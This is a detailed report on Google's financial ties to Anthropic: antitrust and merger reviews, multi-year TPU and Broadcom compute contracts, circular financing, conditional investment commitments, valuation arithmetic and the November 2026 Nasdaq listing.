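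Other parts of the judgment could help Anthropic as a competitor. Google may pay phone makers to install its Gemini app, but not on the condition that they refuse other companies' AI products. It must also provide some of its search data to qualified competitors, which can include companies that offer AI chatbots for answering general questions. The court made no exception for companies that Google partly owns, so Anthropic could apply for the data. It would have to meet security standards and show that it planned to compete in or with the search market.

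Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the finding that Google monopolised search but reverse the decision letting it keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states are also asking for a ban on payments for default placement, Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported. Google is asking the court to overturn the monopoly finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

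The Justice Department and Google jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The main dispute over remedies concerns payments for search traffic, so the appeals seem unlikely to threaten Google's stake in Anthropic. If Google wins, the December judgment would lose its legal basis, and so would the rules in it that could help Anthropic.

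### The UK merger review

On 19 November 2024, the day before the US government proposed its remedies, the CMA decided that it had no power to investigate Google's partnership with Anthropic as a merger. It had asked for comments in the summer and formally opened its inquiry on 24 October, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

The CMA can review a deal only if it brings two businesses under common ownership or control. Control can mean much less than a majority of the votes. The lowest level is "material influence", the ability to affect the other company's commercial policy, such as its strategy and goals. The deal must also be large enough in the UK, measured by the target's sales or by the two companies' share of supply. In 2024, the sales test required UK sales of more than £70 million.

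The CMA looked beyond Google's lack of votes and board seats to the side letter, which gave Google the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. It had learned of this right only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's investment in Anthropic. The CMA accepted that such a right could in principle help an investor influence a company. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. The CMA also found no evidence in the two companies' internal documents that Anthropic deferred to Google when it set commercial policy.

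It then asked whether Google could use its position as a supplier or lender to pressure Anthropic. A lender might, for example, threaten to withdraw a loan unless a company changed its plans. The documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it concerned the technical work of supplying computing and selling Claude through Google's cloud. The agreements did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent before taking a particular action. Anthropic also had other suppliers and continued to raise money from a range of investors.

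The CMA's finding is the best evidence against the US government's concern that Google could gain influence through its capital, because the CMA looked for that influence in the companies' own records. But the finding covers the partnership as it was in 2024, not Google's later investments. The CMA limited its decision to the partnership "in its current form" and finished before the reports of the new $1 billion.

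The partnership also failed the turnover test, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million. The CMA had already found no material influence, so it did not need to decide whether the two companies' share of supply was large enough. It did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition. An Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the decision and called Anthropic "an independent company", the East Anglian Daily Times reported, although the CMA had found only that Google did not have enough influence to bring the deal within its powers.

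### The FTC study

The FTC published its staff report on 17 January 2025, five days before the Financial Times reported Google's new investment. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can order companies to answer questions about their business even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic, and collected their answers until September.

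FTC staff wrote in the study that they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally and had not fully analyzed the market. They described the terms of the deals and identified three possible problems to watch. Cloud companies might limit other AI developers' access to computing or skilled staff. Contracts and technical differences might make it hard for a developer to change its cloud supplier. Cloud companies might also learn confidential information about their partners' models, finances and customers, which they could use to build competing products.

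The last concern applied clearly to Google, which was supplying Anthropic while developing Gemini. Google could benefit from confidential information even if it had no influence over Anthropic's decisions, so the CMA's finding did not address this concern. But the FTC study does not show that Google misused any information. FTC staff warned that some of the terms might not apply to all three partnerships.

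Anthropic's court filings show that readers who applied every term in the FTC staff's study to Google's deal would have greatly overestimated Google's rights. The staff wrote that some partnerships gave the cloud company potential influence through board seats, but Google had none at Anthropic. They also wrote that the cloud companies might eventually acquire their partners outright. Google could not have done this while the 15% cap applied, although the two companies could presumably have agreed to change it.

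The FTC's leaders disagreed about the report. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said it showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive startups of what they need, according to the FTC. Her conclusion was stronger than the staff's list of possible problems. Ferguson agreed with the report only in part in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. He emphasised that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. A few days later, he replaced Khan as chair. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance under the Trump administration was still uncertain.

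## The chip contracts that send money back to Google

When FTC staff studied Google's partnership with Anthropic, press reports put Anthropic's spending commitment to Google at $3 billion or more. By November 2026, Anthropic had promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing over about seven years. Google had also invested much more in Anthropic by then, so some of what Anthropic pays under the contract could be money that Google invested.

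### What a TPU does

A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. To produce each word, a computer multiplies these by numbers that represent the text so far and adds up the results. One answer can take trillions of these steps, and an ordinary processor would spend much of its time fetching numbers from memory. A TPU contains thousands of small multiplying circuits laid out in a grid. Each circuit passes its result straight to the next, so the chip reads from memory less often. GPUs also do many multiplications at once and handle a wider range of work, but a TPU can be cheaper to run on the calculations it suits.

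Google originally kept TPUs for its own use and later began renting them out through Google Cloud, according to *Anthropic Spends Tens of Billions on Google AI Chips*. Since 2026 Anthropic has also had contracts to lease TPUs through Broadcom, an American chip company that helps Google design them.

Anthropic's filing lists Amazon's Trainium chips and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD alongside TPUs, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reported. Anthropic (2026) says this mixture lets it match each job to the chip that suits it best and leaves customers less exposed if one system fails. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* adds that having several suppliers gives Anthropic leverage. It probably also helps Anthropic get enough chips, since demand for its models has repeatedly outrun its computing supply. But engineers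 have to adapt and test their software for each kind of chip.

### One million TPUs

On 23 October 2025, Anthropic and Google announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs. They valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars" and expected it to provide well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Data centre companies measure large projects by the electrical power they draw. A gigawatt, or one billion watts, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It is enough to supply a million chips with about 1,000 watts each, including the equipment around them.

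Anthropic's annualised revenue in September was just over $5 billion, according to AllMind, so even $20 billion of computing would have cost it about four years of revenue at that rate. But the order was for "up to" one million chips, and the companies did not announce a minimum purchase.

Google Cloud (2025) said that Anthropic chose TPUs for their price relative to performance, their efficiency, and its experience with them. Google sells the chips, so its press release is weak evidence for the first two reasons. The third is easier to believe, because Anthropic had been running models on TPUs since 2023. Google's early investments may therefore have helped it win this order.

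Anthropic said in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* that Amazon remained its primary training partner and cloud provider, and said it was still working on the large cluster of Amazon chips the two companies had planned in 2024.

### The agreements of April 2026

On 6 April 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several more gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. It called this its largest computing commitment so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Google Cloud (2026) said Anthropic would get the capacity partly through Google's cloud and partly as Google-built TPUs supplied through Broadcom.

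Broadcom said in a securities filing, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, that about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity would come through Broadcom, and that Anthropic's use of it would depend on Anthropic's "continued commercial success". This was in addition to the gigawatt due in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.

Later in April, Google promised Anthropic a large new cash investment and five gigawatts of computing in the same deal. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* described this as an expansion of the agreement with Broadcom. The five gigawatts may therefore include some or all of the 3.5 gigawatts announced earlier.

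Neither company gave a price. In May, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic would pay Google $200 billion over five years. Its source was one person with knowledge of the agreement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* adds that the payments were for the five gigawatts and would start in 2027. If the figure was right, Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of Google's cloud backlog, which is contracted revenue that Google has not yet earned. The backlog had roughly doubled in three months, to more than $460 billion.

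### What Anthropic must pay Google

Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing gave a different number, a minimum of about $114.5 billion in spending with Google, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). An amended filing on 2 November raised the minimum to $121.3 billion, covering April 2026 to July 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). That averages about $16.5 billion a year.

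Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the machines. If it bought only $100 billion of computing by July 2033, it would have to pay Google most or all of the remaining $21.3 billion, depending on adjustments and exceptions in the contract. It can leave early only if Google seriously breaches the agreement and does not fix the breach.

Anthropic has also agreed to take further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which is not included in the $121.3 billion. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for this capacity, but the amount depends on prices, how much capacity arrives and how suppliers deploy it. Google is one of several suppliers, so an unknown part of the money will go to others.

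The filing does not show whether the reported $200 billion was wrong. Zinner points out that the figure may cover different agreements. It could also be an estimate of Anthropic's spending, which would be higher than the minimum.

### Paying rent with notes

Broadcom supplies the chips and also offers to finance part of the rent. Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU capacity over five years for $125.2 billion, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of this, about a third, in convertible notes.

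An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom rent each quarter, and Anthropic can cover part of it with a note instead of cash. Rijo found that the agreement forbids Broadcom from giving Anthropic cash for any of the notes, so Anthropic can use them only for this rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of certain terms. Each quarter, the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid, and then earns interest itself. A $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years if none of it were repaid or converted.

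The notes give Anthropic time, but it may be less able to use them in a crisis. Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make much of the rent due immediately while limiting its use of the notes. It has already had to put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. It also told investors that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create potential conflicts of interest.

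Outside lenders are paying for some of the chips. In June 2026, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced $35 billion of financing for more than a gigawatt of Anthropic's computing, according to Apollo (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* had described the plan shortly before. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. The financing was for capacity that Anthropic had already announced, so the $35 billion probably pays for part of the Broadcom deal rather than adding to it.

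It is also unclear how much of the rent reaches Google. Google designed the chips and presumably earns something from them, but Broadcom receives the payments first, and Anthropic blacked out the chip prices in the contracts it published.

| Agreement | Amount | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud computing | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach |
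| Google and others, more TPU capacity | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated | deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | depends on delivery, price and deployment |
| Broadcom, TPU lease | $125.2 billion | five years | up to $42 billion payable in notes |
| Amazon, cloud computing | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach |
| Microsoft, cloud computing | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
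| SpaceXAI, Nvidia-based computing | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | either side can cancel from early 2027 with 90 days' notice |

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments came to $900.9 billion by 10 November, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). When the total stood at $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of it was subject to cancellation rights or unmet conditions.

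### Following one dollar

Suppose Google pays Anthropic one dollar for new shares. Anthropic then pays Google a dollar for time on TPUs, which Google records as revenue once it has provided the computing. Google has its dollar back and also owns the shares, but it had to pay for chips and electricity. If the computing cost 60 cents to provide, Google has in effect bought a dollar's worth of shares for 60 cents. Anthropic uses the computing to train a better model and serve more customers. If investors then pay twice as much for Anthropic's shares, Google can record a gain of one dollar without selling its own.

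There is good evidence that Google and Anthropic paid each other. Anthropic's filing shows that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. The two companies signed the computing contract in the same month. According to the filing, some of Google's further financing is also tied to conditions in Anthropic's computing agreements with other companies, so the investment and the chip contracts were not entirely separate deals.

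Google discloses less in its own accounts. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google includes the Anthropic contract in its total cloud backlog without naming the customer. Alphabet also attributes much of its investment gains to an unnamed private company. Amazon, by contrast, said its Anthropic shares were the main reason it raised the value of its private holdings by $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

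Nobody can document that the money Google receives is the same money it invested, because Google's cash goes into the same accounts as cash from customers and other investors, and Anthropic can spend it on anything. The link between Google's computing and the higher share price is also an inference, because Anthropic trains and runs its models on other companies' chips too.

Google's January 2025 investment is the one that most plausibly returned to Google as spending on computing. In the first half of that year, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors almost certainly covered at least half the bill. If annualised revenue grew steadily from about $1 billion in January to just over $5 billion in September, Anthropic took in about $1 billion in the first six months and spent about $2 billion on computing. Google's new investment could have filled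 that gap by itself, but so could part of the $3.5 billion that Anthropic raised in March. Much of the spending would have gone to Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, so some of Google's money may have gone to a competitor.

By 2026 Anthropic no longer needed Google's investment to pay its bills from Google. In the first half of that year, its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used, and Mowshowitz calculated that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Most of Google's latest investment was probably unspent. The money may still have helped Google sell computing, since a supplier has more reason to accept a seven-year commitment from a customer with large reserves.

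Broadcom's notes are a much clearer case of circular financing, because every dollar Broadcom lends through them pays for something Broadcom supplies. Anthropic can't use the money to pay salaries or buy Amazon's chips.

### The risks of circular financing

Critics of these arrangements worry first that a supplier that gives its customer money can report growing orders even if the customer could not have afforded them alone. Other companies may then see a growing market and build more data centres and chip factories to serve it. In *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, Campbell and Pau called Broadcom's backing for the $35 billion chip order a risky way to increase demand.

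The same connections could also spread losses. If Anthropic's sales fell sharply, Google could lose cloud revenue while the value of its shares dropped. Broadcom might have to honour its guarantee while holding notes from a customer in trouble. The lenders could take back the TPUs, but these would be worth less if the AI industry needed fewer chips. A contract that makes Anthropic pay for unused machines would not protect Google if Anthropic had no money.

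Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's computing bills are fixed for years while its customers can leave at any time. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support it.

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the scale of AI financing was making the world's financial system more vulnerable. Its Financial Policy Committee called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). The Bank put the total exposure of six large technology companies, including Alphabet, at just over $4 trillion. This total includes their debts and commitments such as leases and guarantees, and is not a forecast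 of losses. The Bank also expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Morningstar, 2026). Investors in these bonds would bear any losses on them, though they may never have chosen to take a risk on Anthropic.

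### What customers pay for

Anthropic's customers now pay for most of its computing, which is the best answer to the claim of inflated demand. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent 55% of it on computing and infrastructure. In the third quarter alone, revenue was $17.0 billion, more than the $10 billion Google had paid for Anthropic shares that year. That $10 billion would cover about 8% of the minimum Anthropic owes Google under the cloud contract, and the full $40 billion Google promised in April would cover about a third.

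A small part of Anthropic's customer revenue may also be circular, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft all buy its models for their own use or for their products. But supplier financing cannot explain the scale of demand. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in October 2025, and by April 2026 more than 1,000 of them were each spending over $1 million a year.

Anthropic is not reliably profitable despite its revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. Spending on computing and infrastructure rose from about 48% of revenue to 58% between the two quarters. A company that buys extra computing at short notice probably has too little of it, so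 the loss does not suggest weak demand.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. It could cover this with the roughly $147 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. It is less clear whether customers will pay enough to cover later years. Anthropic expects commitments of $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year. It could avoid some of this spending by cancelling contracts, but it can't easily cancel Google's.

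Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows what it will earn. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company prepares for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, a level it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. The rule is cautious, but its value depends on how well Anthropic can estimate the odds in a business whose revenue grew about ninefold in one year.

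Google reportedly invested $1 billion in Anthropic in January 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on computing and infrastructure every nine or ten days. At the average rate of its minimum payments, Anthropic will send $1 billion to Google about every three weeks.

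## The commitment of up to $40 billion in April 2026

On 24 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Google would invest $10 billion in cash at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. Google would also support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Earlier that week Amazon had promised $5 billion and up to $20 billion more. Axios described the investment as a continuation of circular financing in the AI industry.

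Google had made the commitment before the announcement. In its accounts to 31 March, Alphabet (2026) reported a $10.0 billion commitment to a "future private investment" and another $30.0 billion of conditional funding for it. Alphabet did not name the company, but the amounts match Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's later stock market filing also dates Google's share purchase agreement to March. At the end of 2025, Alphabet's funding commitments of this kind totalled only $1.1 billion.

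### Two valuations at the same share price

*Google to invest up to $40bn in AI rival Anthropic* (The News, 2026) gave a valuation of $350 billion for Google's investment and $380 billion for Anthropic's February funding round. Both figures describe the same share price, so the $30 billion difference was not a discount for Google. Investors put $30 billion into Anthropic in February, which took its valuation from $350 billion pre-money to $380 billion post-money.

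Suppose Anthropic had 350 million shares before the February round and sold 30 million new ones at $1,000 each. The old shares would be worth $350 billion at that price, and all 380 million would be worth $380 billion. If Google then paid $10 billion at the same price, it would receive 10 million shares, or about 2.6% of the 390 million then outstanding.

Bloomberg Law explained that the $350 billion was the February valuation without the new money, so Google apparently paid the full February price. If $350 billion had been the value of all 380 million shares in April, the price would have been only about $921 a share, and Google would have received nearly 2.8% of Anthropic.

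The February round was one of four large rounds in 15 months. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* lists each round's amount and post-money valuation, and subtracting the first from the second gives the pre-money valuation.

| Funding round | New money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $58 billion | $61.5 billion |
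| September 2025 | $13 billion | $170 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $350 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $900 billion | $965 billion |

### Money that depends on targets

In milestone funding, an investor promises money in parts and pays each part only when the company reaches an agreed target. Suppose an investor promises a startup $30 million in three equal parts, due when annual sales reach $10 million, $20 million and $40 million. If sales stall at $25 million, the startup receives $20 million and the investor keeps the remaining $10 million. The investor risks less on a company that disappoints. The startup can plan on having more money if it grows, but it can't count on that money in a bad year, when it may need the money most.

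Google's conditional funding runs through 2030. Alphabet reported that it would pay in installments, either as loans or in exchange for shares, if Anthropic achieved "specified operational and financial milestones". Anthropic published its financing agreements with Google as exhibits to its October filing, and Rijo found that the $30 billion depended on revenue targets. Anthropic redacted the targets, so investors can't tell from the exhibits how close it is to receiving the next payment.

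The operational milestones may concern computing. Anthropic's filing ties some of Google's further financing to conditions in its computing agreements with other companies, so revenue growth might not be enough to release all of the money.

Alphabet's description also leaves some doubt about how binding Google's commitment is. Alphabet calls the arrangement a funding commitment but says it includes "rights to participate in future capital funding". A duty to invest would let Anthropic demand the money after meeting a target, whereas a right to invest would let Google decline if it didn't like the price.

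### What Google had paid by June

By 30 June 2026, Alphabet's funding commitments included only $20 billion of the $40 billion. Alphabet no longer listed the firm $10 billion, and the conditional funding had fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion. In *史上最赚钱的投资之一！谷歌对Anthropic持股价值已飙升至1240亿美元*, a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, 董 took the fall in conditional funding to mean that Google had invested about $10 billion more during the quarter.

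That reading leaves out the firm $10 billion, and Google probably paid $20 billion in all. The original cost of Alphabet's shares in private companies rose by $19.2 billion in the first half of 2026, from $28.4 billion to $47.6 billion. SpaceX, in which Google owned about 6%, left this category when it listed in June, so the increase would otherwise have been larger. If Google had paid Anthropic only $10 billion, more than $9 billion of the increase would have had to come from other investments.

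Anthropic's May funding round also suggests that Google made two payments. Anthropic (2026) said the $65 billion round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Most or all of the other $10 billion probably came from Google, because Microsoft had also promised to invest, but only up to $5 billion.

Amazon's payments make it less likely that Google's part of the May round was the firm $10 billion announced in April. By November 2024 Amazon had promised $8 billion, which it paid in instalments. It added $5 billion in April 2026, for a total of $13 billion. EconoTimes later reported that Amazon's accounts listed $18 billion invested. The extra $5 billion matches Amazon's contribution to the May round, so that contribution was probably part of its conditional $20 billion. If Google did the same, its $10 billion in that round was the first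 part of its conditional $30 billion, and it paid the firm $10 billion separately.

Anthropic's filing shows only about $10 billion of share purchases by Google under the March agreement. This does not rule out a second payment, because the filing treats the conditional money as a separate financing facility.

Alphabet did not disclose which target, if any, Anthropic had met. A revenue target seems most likely. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, so it could have reached a first target within weeks. The companies could also have agreed to bring a payment forward so that Google could join the May round.

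Google does not seem to have paid any more of the conditional money over the summer. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November with its partners' filings and still listed a $20.0 billion commitment from Alphabet to "a private company". Any shares Google bought at the November listing would reduce the remaining facility by their purchase price, up to $10 billion.

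### Amazon's investments

By the time of Google's January 2025 investment, Amazon had promised Anthropic more money than Google had. Amazon first invested in 2023, promising up to $4 billion, and doubled its commitment to $8 billion in November 2024. In April 2026 it promised less than Google, both up front and in total.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Paid or promised by March 2025 | more than $3 billion | $8 billion |
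| Immediate investment, April 2026 | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Conditional funding, April 2026 | up to $30 billion | up to $20 billion |
| Main published condition | revenue targets | units of computing capacity |
| Form of existing investment | shares without votes | preferred shares without votes, and convertible notes |
| Limit on ownership | 14.99% | 12% |

Anthropic also blacked out the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's payments, but the published conditions suggest that Google and Amazon face different risks. Google's payments depend on whether Anthropic sells enough to its customers. Amazon's depend on capacity, so Amazon may have to invest more as Anthropic uses more of its machines, even if Anthropic's sales are disappointing. The difference may be smaller in practice because Anthropic needs computing to earn revenue and some of Google's payments also have computing conditions.

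Amazon's investment is also more complicated. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reported that in April Amazon valued its holding at about $74 billion, with $42.2 billion in convertible notes and the rest in preferred shares. Preferred shareholders usually have priority over ordinary shareholders if a company fails or is sold. By the end of September, Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion and its preferred shares at $92.5 billion.

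Amazon's 12% ownership cap may explain why it still had so many notes. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Amazon valued its preferred shares at about $56.40 for each ordinary share they represent, and its notes at about $79.44. Amazon therefore had the equivalent of about 1.6 billion shares and could receive about 1.8 billion more by converting the notes. At the May price of $58.90 a share (adjusted for a later split), a valuation of $965 billion implies about 16.4 billion shares in total. Amazon's preferred shares would make up about 10% of the company, and converting all the notes would raise its stake to about 21%, far above the cap. It would probably have to sell shares as it converted.

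Amazon holds all of Anthropic's outstanding notes, and Anthropic recorded a charge of $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 because they rose in value. Google's shares in Anthropic also rose in value but caused no such charge.

Even the two parties to the notes value them differently. On the same date, Anthropic recorded them at $130.5 billion and Amazon at $146.2 billion. Some difference is normal because a borrower considers its own credit when valuing its debt, but Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for a gap of $15.7 billion.

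### Whether Google bought cheaply

Five weeks after Google's announcement, Anthropic had a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The rise in the value of Google's shares is better measured from $380 billion, the valuation after February's round, to $900 billion, the valuation before May's. Fortune (2026) described a jump from $350 billion to $965 billion, which suggests that the shares had become almost 2.8 times as valuable, but the first figure excludes the money raised in February and the second includes the money raised in May.

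On that basis, the share price rose to about 2.4 times its February level, if Anthropic issued few other shares between the rounds. The $10 billion that Google invested at the February price would have been worth about $24 billion by the end of May. Anthropic's other shareholders bore the cost, because at the May price Anthropic could have raised the same money by selling about 1.1% of the company instead of 2.6%.

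Google can reply that it paid the price set in the last completed round. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue led that round, which raised $30 billion at the same valuation. A sale of that size is better evidence of a price than an offer that may never be completed. Google had also committed its money by the end of March, no more than two months after the round.

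But Anthropic's business was growing so fast that a two-month-old price was out of date. Its annualised revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early April. Google invested at less than 13 times this revenue, while investors in the May round paid about 20 times. The News also cited media reports that venture capital firms had offered to invest at valuations of up to $800 billion. In March, investors had valued OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, at $852 billion, much more than the valuation at which Google invested in Anthropic.

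Google therefore got the shares for its first $10 billion at a low price, and Anthropic probably knew the price was low. It may have accepted because Google could also supply computing, which a venture capital firm could not. Anthropic had been struggling to get enough chips to serve its customers, and a delay might have cost it more than the extra shares. As long as the chip prices remain secret, it is impossible to work out how much of the discount was given in return for computing.

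The February price probably did not extend to the conditional $30 billion. Neither company announced a price for that money, but Alphabet accounts for the conditional funding as a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. If the contract had let Google buy another $20 billion of shares at the February price, those shares would have been worth about $47 billion in June. Alphabet would then have had a very valuable asset, even with some doubt about whether Anthropic would meet its targets. Instead, it recorded a liability of $457 million. Google will therefore most likely pay close to the market price at the time of each investment.

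The ownership cap also makes a fixed low price unlikely. At the February price, the full $40 billion would have bought about 9.5% of Anthropic. Google owned 14% in March 2025, and the rounds of September 2025 and February 2026 would have diluted this to about 12% if Google bought no more shares. Another $40 billion at that price would have raised its stake to about 20%, above the 14.99% limit, unless Google sold shares or later rounds diluted its stake heavily.

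### How the deal differed from the 2025 investment

Even without the conditional money, Google's April commitment was ten times the $1 billion reported in January 2025, but Anthropic's valuation had risen so much that the larger sum bought little more of the company. At a valuation of $60 billion in early 2025, $1 billion would have bought about 1.7% of Anthropic, compared with 2.6% for $10 billion in 2026. Alphabet also grew, but more slowly, so the investment rose from about one day of its revenue to about eight days.

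The public learned much more about the second deal than about the first. In January 2025, reporters had only anonymous sources and no price. In April 2026, Anthropic itself announced the amount and valuation. Alphabet's quarterly accounts then let readers track the unpaid balance, and Anthropic published the contracts when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Google was still not especially open about the investment. Cape Fear Advisors found that Alphabet did not name Anthropic anywhere in its 2026 filings.

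In 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion but guaranteed only $10 billion, with the rest depending on Anthropic's performance. None of the reports in 2025 mentioned performance targets. Google had also agreed in 2023 to pay some of its money later, but the companies did not announce any conditions for those payments.

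## The November 2026 listing and what the 2025 money became

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Until then, the only prices for Google's stake came from funding rounds several months apart. The listing gave the shares a public price, and Anthropic's listing documents show how many Google owns.

### The offering

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time. On 17 November, Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders were offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later they raised the number to 980 million and set the price at $83, as Anthropic (2026) announced. This made the offering the largest IPO on record, worth $81.3 billion, about $20 billion more than the original number of shares would have raised at $74, the middle of the range.

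The underwriters fully exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic at the same price, which brought the public offering to $93.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to selling shareholders. Google and six other companies bought a further $26.0 billion of shares privately, for a total of $119.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). News reports use all three totals for the same listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says Anthropic would keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses.

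The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), but closed that day at just over $97. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that worries about AI had pushed the main US stock indexes to seven-month lows that day. The shares fell another 8.5% on 20 November, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026), and closed at $88.91, still 7% above the offer price.

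The press valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) describes this as a fully diluted valuation, which includes shares that people have a right to receive later, for example through staff options or convertible notes. It implies about 18 billion shares, but only about 13.2 billion existed when the offering closed, and those were worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each.

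EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) noted that some people had expected a $2 trillion valuation. Anthropic reached that level only briefly, at the opening price.

### Google's $10 billion purchase

In a private placement, a company sells shares directly to chosen investors, outside the public offering. According to Anthropic's filing in early November, Google had an option to take part in the placement but had not yet used it. By 17 November, Google had agreed to buy about $10 billion of Class N stock, the shares without general voting rights that Anthropic's business partners hold.

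Nvidia also agreed to buy $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). AMD bought $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, which leaves roughly $2.5 billion for Microsoft and two suppliers to the chip industry, Micron and TSMC Partners. Amazon did not take part.

Google paid $83 a share, the same price as the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that Google would have received 135,135,135 shares at $74 each. At $83, Google received about 120 million shares for its $10 billion.

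The agreement also let Anthropic sell Google fewer shares if the full $10 billion purchase would have taken Google above an ownership threshold in its contract. Anthropic could have covered the rest of the $10 billion with a "rollover note", a form of loan. For example, if Google had room under the threshold for only 100 million shares, it would have paid $8.3 billion for those and lent Anthropic the other $1.7 billion.

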